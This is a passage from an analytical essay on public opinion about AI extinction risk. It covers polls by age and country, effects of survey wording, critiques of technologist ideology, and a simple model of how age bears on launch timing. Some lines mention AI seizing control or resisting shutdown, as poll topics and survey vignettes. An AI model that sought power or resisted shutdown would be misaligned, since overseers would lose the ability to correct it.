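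Quinnipiac University also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Human misuse worried 52% of respondents more, and autonomous AI worried 33% more. Respondents had to choose one even if both frightened them, so the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI could be higher than 33%. The result also means that the 73% should not be read as the share who expect a machine takeover, because a person who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sincerely give the same answer.

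In 2023 YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. But it also found that older Americans were less concerned about extinction in general. Young people may find human extinction from any cause easier to imagine or more upsetting, in which case the gap is weak evidence of their opinion of AI.

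Older people may be less concerned because they have fewer years left to live. An 80-year-old who thinks AI might destroy humanity in 2070 may feel sorry about it without being anxious. Remaining lifespan can't so easily explain the Rethink Priorities results, because that poll asked everyone how likely AI was to cause extinction within ten years and within fifty, so people with the same forecast should give the same answer at any age. Yet older respondents were less inclined to think extinction at all likely. That looks like a real difference of opinion, and it is consistent with their greater doubt that AI will ever outthink people.

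The oldest group in the Rethink Priorities poll was the most supportive of a pause in some AI research, but it was not the group that most feared extinction.

All these age results date from the first months after ChatGPT became famous. Concern about AI ending the human race has since grown among Americans overall, and YouGov (2025) recorded an increase within a few months of March 2025. Young adults' general opinion of AI has also changed a lot since 2023, so the twofold gap may no longer hold.

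### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew's best-known question on AI asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. It does not mention extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives six years of answers by age, the latest from 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

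| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65+ | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

In Pew's 2023 poll, the over-65s were the most concerned about AI in daily life, at 61%, compared with 42% of the under-30s. YouGov found the under-30s twice as worried about extinction that same year. The age patterns for daily life and extinction therefore ran in opposite directions, so Pew's figures cannot substitute for a poll on existential risk.

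Rethink Priorities found further signs that the two worries are separate. It estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Worry was more closely tied to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting it to cause extinction or surpass human intelligence. People can picture losing a job more easily than human extinction, and they can prepare for it.

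The national figure has barely changed since 2023, but concern among under-30s rose by 13 points, passing half for the first time, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12. In 2023 the older group was 17 points more concerned than the younger, and by 2026 it was 8 points less concerned. If each group had 500 respondents a year, sampling error after weighting would usually produce changes of no more than about eight points, so both changes are probably real, though their exact size is uncertain.

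Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, so nearly all of the fall in concern was matched by a rise in mixed feelings. The same share fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026 among people under 30.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) reports a February survey in which 48% of under-30s expected AI's impact on society over the next twenty years to be negative, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. But 21% of the older group said they were not sure, compared with 8% of the younger. Excluding those who were unsure, the negative share is 52% for the under-30s and 43% or 44% for each of the three older groups, so pessimism doesn't decline steadily with age.

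People under 30 were less pessimistic about their own lives than about society. Still, 37% expected a negative effect on themselves, the highest share of any age group.

### Did anyone change their mind?

An age group's answers can change because people in it change their minds or because different people are now in it. The 50-to-64 band covers fifteen birth years. Between 2021 and 2026, the oldest five moved out and five younger ones moved in, so about a third of the band's members were new.

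Concern in the band rose from 41% to 47% over those five years, but in principle this could have happened without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that in 2021, 35% of people aged 60 to 64 and 44% of those aged 50 to 59 were concerned, which gives an average of 41% for the band. By 2026 the older group has left the band. If 53% of the people who replaced them had been concerned all along, the average becomes 47%.

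The example is possible but not very plausible. Pew found in 2021 that only 34% of people aged 30 to 49 were concerned, so the rate among the oldest members of that group would have had to be 19 points above the group's average. It is more likely that many people in their fifties changed their minds, as other Americans did.

Turnover explains the fall after 2023 even less well. Only a fifth of the age group changed in those three years, so the newcomers would have had to be 60 points less concerned than the people they replaced to produce a 12-point drop. If the newcomers resembled the 30-to-49s of 2023, and those who left resembled the over-65s, turnover would have lowered concern by less than three points. Many people in their fifties and early sixties therefore became less worried, unless sampling error badly exaggerated the fall.

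Concern among the under-30s rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, though only about a sixth of the group was new by then. For turnover alone to explain the rise, the newcomers would have to be 96 points more concerned than the people who had turned 30. Many young people therefore changed their minds, and they did so faster than older people, which looks like a period effect that was stronger among the young. Worry about jobs is an obvious possible explanation.

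Interviewing the same people twice avoids most of this guesswork. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 Americans who answered in both February–March and June–July 2026. The share of all respondents who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years fell from 42% to 39%, a difference well within chance. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64. Either many people changed their minds in opposite directions, so the average barely changed, or they had no settled opinion and picked a slightly different answer the second time.

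The Annenberg Public Policy Center, like Pew, found that under-30s were the most pessimistic age group. In its summer wave, 47% of them expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of over-65s. The under-30s' figure had been 53% in the spring, but with about 215 people in that group the margin of error is roughly nine points, so the drop is not evidence that young people have become less pessimistic.

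### Jobs

Young Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 thought in 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. People aged 30 to 64 were equally likely to think so, compared with 63% of over-65s. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a similar rise among adults under 30, from 62% to 75% in one year, but people aged 45 to 59 were more pessimistic, at 84%.

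Other polls give conflicting results for young people. An earlier Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs, whereas CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect a reduction in jobs. Most people of every age expect job losses, and the differences between age groups are small enough for a change of wording or sample to reorder them.

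Whether a question mentions family can change how worry about losing work to AI appears to vary with age. In the YouGov poll of May 2026 for The Economist, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depended on, compared with 51% of all adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked only about losing one's own job or hours, and people aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, at 44%, compared with 29% of under-30s and 8% of over-65s. Most of the over-65s (73%) were not working, and retired people have no job of their own to lose but may still worry about a relative's.

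In the May poll, 33% of the under-30s also said they were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, the highest share of any age group, and 45% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone. They were less likely than the over-65s to say that AI was developing too fast (64% against 79%). In Pew's February survey, by contrast, only 14% of the under-30s expected AI to have a positive impact on society, a slightly smaller share than in any other age group.

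The results may differ partly because the polls asked about different periods. Pew asked about the next twenty years and YouGov about the long term, and a 22-year-old could expect two bad decades in the job market followed by something better. The answer options also differed, since Pew let people say that good and bad effects would be equal. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and the young people who join one may like technology more than other young people do. In both polls, young pessimists outnumbered young optimists.

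None of these job questions measures existential concern. A student can be certain that AI will ruin the market for junior lawyers and still think talk of extinction is absurd. A pensioner with an index-linked income can just as consistently worry about extinction but not about jobs.

### How wording changes the answer

Polls that ask about extinction give totals between 9% and 73%. Two of the 2023 figures in the table below are from YouGov, and Rethink Priorities quoted them when it set out to test them. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), also in the table, reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters.

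| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov, 2023 | AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, no time limit | 44% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI might end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
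| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The last column can't be read as a trend. The 2026 polls alone differ by 46 points, probably in large part because some asked whether people were concerned and others asked whether they thought the outcome likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully say both that it is unlikely and that it worries them a great deal. Rethink Priorities noted that "concerned" could mean that a person thinks the outcome is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or loses sleep over it. Quinnipiac's "could potentially" is even easier to agree with, because it includes even a tiny chance.

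The choice between "concerned" and "likely" cannot fully explain the differences between polls, since YouGov got almost the same total with both words in 2023. The time limit matters too. Rethink Priorities' figure more than doubled when the deadline went from ten years to fifty, and YouGov's figure, with no deadline, was double the fifty-year one. Events may also explain some of the difference between the 2026 polls, because Quinnipiac interviewed people after a summer of AI incidents and YouGov before it.

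The list of answers can also affect how people respond. YouGov offered "somewhat likely", which a vaguely uneasy person can choose without much commitment. Rethink Priorities offered both "slightly likely" and "moderately likely", and its totals excluded anyone who chose "slightly likely". According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% chose "moderate" or higher when Politico offered a range of risk levels in September 2026.

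Asking for a number can also misrepresent people's views. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand. If the lowest bracket is "0 to 10%", they will tick it, and an analyst who uses the midpoint will record 5%, which is fifty times too high. Brackets that go down to one in a million would capture their view much better, but might suggest to other people that tiny answers are the sensible ones. If respondents write in their own percentage, the same person may round to 0 or 1, and someone with no opinion may write 50 to mean that it could go either way.

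Leaving out "not sure" is especially risky for comparisons by age. In Pew's February survey, negative and unsure answers together came to 56% for both under-30s and over-65s. If Pew had removed the "not sure" option and everyone who used it had chosen a negative answer, the 13-point age gap in negative answers would have vanished. If they had all chosen a positive answer, the gap would have stayed at 13 points, and the older group would have appeared much more hopeful than the younger.

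Mentioning AI raises concern. In 2023 YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, a smaller share than were concerned about AI ending it. The first figure should be at least as high, since AI is one of the possible causes. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than the broader event that contains it.

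People might also hide their opinions for fear of seeming hysterical or naive. Rethink Priorities tested this by asking respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, somewhat above the 9% of respondents who said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have hidden their own fears or overestimated other people's.

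The totals are lower when polls ask people to choose between AI and other dangers. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. The AI figure is low partly because the question leaves out people who rank AI a close second. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three causes, and 26% picked a pandemic, more than three times the earlier share. Nuclear war rose much less, to 55%, because so many people had already put it first.

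AI fares worse against everyday political issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely.

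## National opinion and the culture of technologists

Most of the polls that report attitudes to AI by age come from the United States, where people are unusually worried about it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how adults in 25 countries answered Pew's question about AI in daily life in the first half of 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, a share matched only in Italy, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

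People often attribute such gaps to culture, which may mean a nation's religion, stories and institutions. Critics of the AI industry use the same word for the smaller community of people who build AI, and say that this community's hopes and fears explain why anyone expects superintelligence.

### What the multi-country surveys found

The table gives Pew's results for eight of the 25 countries, in percentages. The last column leaves out everyone who felt equally concerned and excited or gave no answer.

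| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | No answer | Concerned, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 83 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 | 81 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 75 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 1 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 64 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 63 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 54 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 42 |

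India's figure for concern is low partly because a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Among those who answered, 26% were mainly concerned, close to the Japanese figure. Japan's results are similar to Germany's. South Korea and Israel were the only two of the 25 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026. Its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 10% a positive one, while most called it mixed. Canadians, Australians and the British were also more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere. Pew found a similar divide, with an average of 46% mainly concerned about AI in these four countries, compared with 33% in the other 21 it surveyed.

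The third large survey, conducted by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) between November 2024 and January 2025, asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about their trust in AI. To make the questions concrete, the researchers randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, medical AI, hiring software, or AI in general. In advanced economies 39% trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones, and the difference remained after adjusting for age and education.

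Trusting a program to read medical scans, or being excited about AI in daily life, doesn't show what a person thinks about superintelligence. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found AGI "almost absent" from the empirical ones. About 71 of the studies covered the United States and about 21 covered China. The surveys can therefore show where people like AI, but ranking countries by fear of extinction would require different questions.

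### Age outside the United States

In 18 of Pew's 25 countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was especially wide in Greece, where Pew's chapter *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) reports shares of 59% and 18%. In the United States the gap was small, and a year later Americans under 30 were more worried than those aged 50 to 64. Young Americans may therefore be an exception, though no repeat of the international survey shows whether young people elsewhere have since moved the same way.

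Young people had also heard far more about AI. In South Korea, 52% of adults under 35 had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Many older people probably knew little about AI beyond its name when they gave their views. In many countries, they were also less likely to answer the question about concern.

Age differences explain little of the variation in concern between countries. If people over 50 were 20 points more concerned than younger adults everywhere, a country where they made up 55% of adults would be six points more concerned overall than one where they made up 25%. That would account for most of the nine-point gap between Japan and India. But the Japanese were 22 points less concerned than Americans, even though Japan's population is older.

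### China

Pew did not survey China, so the figures on Chinese opinion come from online panels. KPMG found consistently high adoption, trust and acceptance of AI in six emerging economies: China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In a 2024 Ipsos survey quoted in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

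Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI, so an online panel will tend to exaggerate a country's enthusiasm, and will do so more where more people are offline. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes as a national priority. Nobody knows how much either problem adds to the 83%.

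Several leading Chinese scientists have warned publicly about losing control of AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction that Klainerman recalls. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and drew up a list of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Zhang, Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao signed it. China's cybersecurity standards committee also issued a safety framework in September 2024 that lists the risk that AI could one day seek power and try to seize control from people.

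These documents are good evidence that fear of uncontrolled AI isn't peculiar to English-speaking countries. But a few prominent people wrote or signed them, so they can't show how many Chinese researchers share that fear. The closest evidence on that is AI Impacts' finding that researchers who studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, but that group includes Indians, Koreans and Japanese. If Chinese researchers resemble the rest of the group, they are at least as worried about catastrophe as American researchers, even though the Chinese public likes AI products. Inferring low existential concern from national enthusiasm would then be wrong for China, the country people most often cite.

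### Japan

The evidence for Japan's reputation for loving robots is weak. Writers usually credit the reputation to Shinto, which allows that objects may have spirits, or to friendly fictional machines such as Astro Boy. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a questionnaire study of 467 people in seven countries, about half of them recruited from online communities for owners and fans of Sony's robot dog. The Americans were the most positive about robots, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests.

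Later studies summarised by Biały and colleagues show that Japanese respondents' support for AI depends on the task. In a 2018 study, they supported AI for disaster prevention but opposed it for raising children and for personal care. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 people, many preferred human caregivers, even though Japan is short of them. Pew's finding that 55% of Japanese adults were equally excited and concerned about AI is more consistent with these mixed views than with the idea that Japan is at ease with machines.

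### Income and growth

The most common economic explanation is that people in poorer, fast-growing countries see new technology as progress, while people in rich countries see it as a threat to what they have. The split KPMG found between advanced and emerging economies supports this explanation. So does research from India and Nigeria, where Biały and colleagues report that people often associate AI with modernisation.

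Several countries do not fit this explanation well. South Korea, Israel and Japan are rich, but in all three the share of people mainly concerned about AI was below Pew's median of 34%. Brazil is much poorer, yet 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned. Japan's economy has also grown slowly for three decades, so expectations of rapid growth are unlikely to explain its low concern. Norway, Switzerland and Singapore are among the richest countries, and KPMG reports comparatively high trust in AI in all three. None of these surveys tests economic growth as a separate influence.

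Poushter and colleagues report a strong correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of its people who have heard a lot about AI. But their data give only weak support to the idea that rich countries worry more because they know more. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between hearing a lot about AI and being mainly concerned is only about 0.36, and excluding people who gave no answer lowers it to about 0.23. With so few countries, either figure could be due to chance.

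The pattern across countries is reversed within many of them. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. These correlations don't show whether telling people more about AI would calm them, alarm them or do neither.

### Trust in government

Trust has more data behind it than any other explanation. Pew asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and the answers at the extremes line up with concern:

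| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 32% |
| Israel | 72% | 21% |
| United States | 44% | 50% |
| Greece | 22% | 47% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts trust in government on AI at 54% on average globally, 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. Rice and Wu's *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines religion, education, age and trust in institutions across 20 economies. According to Biały and colleagues, trust in institutions, support for science funding and frequent reading of science news reliably predicted trust in AI. Support for AI ranged from 84.5% in India to 43.4% in France.

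KPMG also found, using a statistical model, that its "institutional pathway" had the strongest influence on trust in AI. But that pathway includes confidence that companies and other bodies will develop AI in the public interest, which is nearly the same as trust in AI, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising. KPMG adds that its models show associations and do not establish causes.

The Indian result suggests that some of these answers have little to do with AI. Only 46% of Indian adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, yet 89% trusted India to regulate it. So at least 43% trusted their country to regulate something they had not reported hearing about. They were presumably judging their government in general, or being polite to the interviewer.

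Trust also varies within a country and can change over time. In March 2025, two months into a Republican presidency, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. A change of party in the White House could plausibly reverse that gap. Trust and attitudes to AI may also influence each other, since someone who already likes AI has less reason to demand much of its regulators.

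Some researchers look for a more durable trait in uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how uncomfortable a society's people are with ambiguity. Biały and colleagues cite a study in which people in countries that score high on it, such as Poland, France and Italy, were more likely to want strong oversight of AI. But uncertainty avoidance predicts concern about AI poorly. Japan and South Korea score high on the usual index and the United States fairly low, which would wrongly suggest that Americans are less concerned.

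### Religion and fiction

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal have done the most systematic work on stories about AI. In a 2019 paper, they drew on about 300 works, mostly from the English-speaking West, and sorted the themes into four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope of immortality is paired with the fear of losing one's humanity, and the hope of dominating others is paired with the fear of a machine uprising.

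With Kate Coughlan, they presented these eight narratives to a representative sample of the British public. Only two produced more excitement than concern: AI making life easier and AI extending life. The idea of AI becoming more powerful than people was among the best known. The results show that the themes of fiction are familiar and that many frighten people, but they cannot show that fiction caused the fear. People who had never seen a film about killer robots might also dislike the idea of an uprising.

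*Imagining AI*, a 2023 collection edited by Cave and Dihal, extends the comparison to other parts of the world. In one essay, Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought does not set humans above the rest of nature, and so leaves Chinese thinkers less disturbed by the prospect of a superior intelligence. This hypothesis is about philosophers and is based on texts. To test it on the public, a pollster would have to check whether Chinese people who hold such beliefs more strongly are also less afraid of superintelligence.

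National figures give little support to the idea that religion explains concern about AI. More than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian, compared with one or two per cent of Japanese people, but South Koreans were less concerned about AI. Kenya and South Africa are mostly Christian and below Pew's median for concern, while Australia is largely secular and near the top. Fiction also seems a weak explanation for national differences, because audiences in South Korea and Japan have seen *The Terminator* too.

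How quickly attitudes change is better evidence against both. KPMG repeated some of its questions in 17 countries it had surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to 75% in two years, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. Brazil's religions and favourite stories cannot have changed much in that time. They may still influence what people fear when something new appears, but they did not stop opinion from changing.

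### Translation and habits of answering

Some of the differences between countries may come from how people understand the survey questions. "Concerned" lacks an exact equivalent in some languages, so a translator may have to choose between a word closer to "interested" and one closer to "afraid". KPMG used back translation, in which a second translator turns the foreign text back into English so that researchers can compare it with the original. This method catches wrong words, but it doesn't address a difficulty that GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes. AI is itself "a varied and shifting concept", so two people can read the same correct translation and think of different machines.

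People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Psychologists have found that Japanese respondents choose middle options more often than Americans do, which may be why so many of them answered "equally concerned and excited". Leaving out the middle answers, as in the last column of the first table, moves Japan closer to the United States but leaves a gap of 19 points, which a habit of choosing the middle cannot easily explain.

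Interview methods also varied. Pew interviewed people in person in ten countries, where just over 30% on average were mainly concerned, and by telephone in 13, where the average was 36%. In the United States and Australia, most people answered online, and about half were concerned. People may admit more worry online than in person. However, the countries with in-person interviews are mostly poorer, so nobody can separate the effect of the interview method from that of the country. Ipsos, which works mainly online, also finds that people in English-speaking countries are more nervous, which suggests that at least part of their concern is real.

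Researchers could measure such habits directly by asking everybody to rate the same short stories, such as one about a hospital that lets a program choose treatments without a doctor, or one about a system that resists being switched off. If Japanese respondents called the hospital story "somewhat worrying" and Americans called it "very worrying", an analyst could adjust their other answers to account for the difference.

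### The singularity as a religious hope

Culture can also mean the shared ideas of a much smaller group, technologists. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that the best-known people predicting superintelligence had retold an old religious story in technological terms. His main examples were the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and he also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University.

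Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings, as Geraci reads them, divide the world into good and evil and describe believers as alienated from it. They promise that God will soon replace it with a better one, where the faithful will live in purified bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the division is between machine intelligence and the limited, mortal body. Evolution or accelerating technological progress, rather than God, guarantees the outcome, and people escape death by moving their minds into machines. Pattie Maes's colleagues, who hoped to live just long enough to be uploaded, and the believers the journalist Joel Garreau met both fit this account closely.

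Geraci's parallel includes escape from death and a guaranteed outcome, which makes it more specific than a story with a bad present, a turning point and a better future. That story fits any forecast of a large and welcome change, as well as a plan to cure malaria. The two specific features also make it possible to identify the people whom Geraci's parallel fits.

Belief in a guaranteed paradise describes Kurzweil far better than it describes many of the people who now expect superintelligence. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%, and someone who thought paradise was guaranteed would not give that answer. Vinge and Hinton both expected machines to surpass people and described the prospect as dangerous.

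Geraci's defenders can answer that apocalypses have always included destruction as well as salvation. The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork, online and in person, among groups interested in superintelligence and among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, she describes optimism at a transhumanist event and, elsewhere, despair about the same predicted future. But if hope, fear and a mixture of the two all count as apocalyptic, no survey of technologists' feelings could count against the religious reading.

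### An ideological lineage

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements. Their paper *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) takes its acronym from transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were transhumanists of the late 1980s and 1990s who wanted unlimited growth in life and intelligence, and longtermists hold that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics and still carry some of its assumptions, especially about ranking people by intelligence.

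Their argument contains several claims that need separate evidence. The historical link to eugenics is real in at least one case. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They also say the movements caused the race to build AGI, and can point to funding as evidence. Peter Thiel backed DeepMind after meeting its founders around a conference on the singularity in 2010, and Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

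The movements may have started the AI race, but later investment makes it harder to argue that they still drive it, because companies outside them have ample reason to continue. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have since put far larger sums into AI, and the hope of profit explains that spending without any ideology. In China, DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to artificial superintelligence.

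Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything because testing requires a statement of what the system is for. They would prefer developers to build tools with a defined purpose. Whether they are right has nothing to do with Julian Huxley, and an engineer could accept or reject the argument regardless of their opinion of effective altruism.

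The usual reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. The idea is also older than effective altruism. In 1951 Turing expected that machines would eventually take control, and the computer scientists polled in 1972 were divided over a machine takeover. Some members of the seven movements want to build AGI as fast as possible and others want governments to prevent it, so the label "TESCREAL" is a poor guide to which policy a person supports.

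Why people hold a belief does matter for how much weight to give their testimony. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is close, and then hears most AI developers say that it is. If developers would say so 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the outsider should raise the estimate to about 33%. If ideology or money would lead them to say so 80% of the time whether or not it is true, their opinion provides no evidence, and the outsider should stay at 20%. The estimate shouldn't fall below 20%, because a bad motive isn't evidence that the claim is false.

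The same test applies to sceptics. A professor has a reason to doubt that superintelligence is coming if it might make their life's work redundant, and a critic of the AI industry may have a reason to dismiss the industry's warnings.

### How common such beliefs are

Geraci, Singler, and Gebru and Torres rely on books, fieldwork and the history of ideas. These methods are good for showing how beliefs fit together and how people come to hold them, but not for estimating how many technologists share those beliefs, because the people who write books about the singularity or attend transhumanist events are the ones who care most about it.

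Interviews have a similar limit even when the researcher chooses people at random. If none of 30 randomly chosen engineers hopes to upload their mind, the true share among all engineers could still be as high as about 10%. If the researcher chooses the 30 because they are interesting, the result can't be used to estimate the share.

Most of the AI experts in Field's 2025 survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, a basic idea in the writings of the people Gebru and Torres criticise. This suggests that those writings have not shaped the whole profession. They may have had more influence on narrower groups, since many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting.

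A survey could go further by asking AI developers whether they hope to live indefinitely, which movements they identify with, and when they expect superintelligence. The answers would show whether developers who hope to escape death expect superintelligence sooner, as Geraci's account and the Maes-Garreau law both suggest. They would not settle Gebru and Torres's causal claim, which could be true even if almost no engineers shared the ideology. A few founders and early investors might have been enough to start the race, and the evidence about them is in letters, company records and investment decisions.

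## Whether a person's age changes the case for speed

A person who hopes superintelligence will save them from death has a reason to want it soon, and the reason grows stronger with age. If a safe superintelligence could cure ageing, most 30-year-olds could wait decades for developers to reduce the danger and still benefit, but most 80-year-olds would die during the wait. Old people would therefore gain more from an early launch and young people more from caution, even if they all agreed about the risk. This argument is separate from the Maes-Garreau law, which is about the dates people predict.

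*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions that people now alive may die this century unless advanced technology saves them. Bostrom later modeled this idea mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A simpler rule shows how a person's age affects the case for speed.

### When another year is worth the wait

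Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone, d the amount by which a year of safety work would cut that chance, and m a person's chance of dying from other causes during the year. If developers launch now, the person survives with probability 1 − p. If developers wait, the person has to live through the year and then survive a safer launch. Someone who cares only about reaching the world after the launch should prefer to wait when:

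(1 − m)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p

This is the same as d > m(1 − p)/(1 − m), or roughly d > m(1 − p) when m is small.

In the United States, roughly 0.1% of 30-year-olds and 5% of 80-year-olds die within a year. If p is 20% and a year of work would cut it by one percentage point (both figures are invented), waiting that year raises the 30-year-old's chance of survival from 80% to 80.9% but lowers the 80-year-old's from 80% to 77%. The table shows how large a cut in p would make waiting worthwhile.

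| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Cut needed at age 30 | Cut needed at age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 points | 5.0 points |
| 20% | 0.08 points | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 0.05 points | 2.6 points |
| 80% | 0.02 points | 1.1 points |

If an immediate launch carries a 5% risk of death, the 80-year-old breaks even by waiting a year only if the work done in that year removes the risk completely. Nobody gains from waiting if they are more likely to die during the year than in the launch. At an 80% risk, even the 80-year-old should wait if a year of work would cut the risk by little more than one percentage point, because an immediate launch would probably kill them. A pessimistic old person can therefore favour delay for purely selfish reasons.

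Age matters to the case for speed only because it affects the chance of dying soon. A 30-year-old whose illness has a 20% chance of killing them this year has more reason to hurry than a healthy 80-year-old.

For longer delays, people can apply the rule again each year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, a 30-year-old should keep waiting while the risk is above about 1%, and an 80-year-old only while it is above about 34%. The 30-year-old's threshold rises as they age. If the risk starts at 20%, they would begin to favour a launch in their late forties, when the risk had fallen to about 3%.

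But younger people might be in charge by then. Bostrom warns that if the people who control the launch are never very old or very ill, each new group may find its own reasons to delay, and the launch may never happen.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once.

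If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when p is below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the original 40, the limit falls to 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

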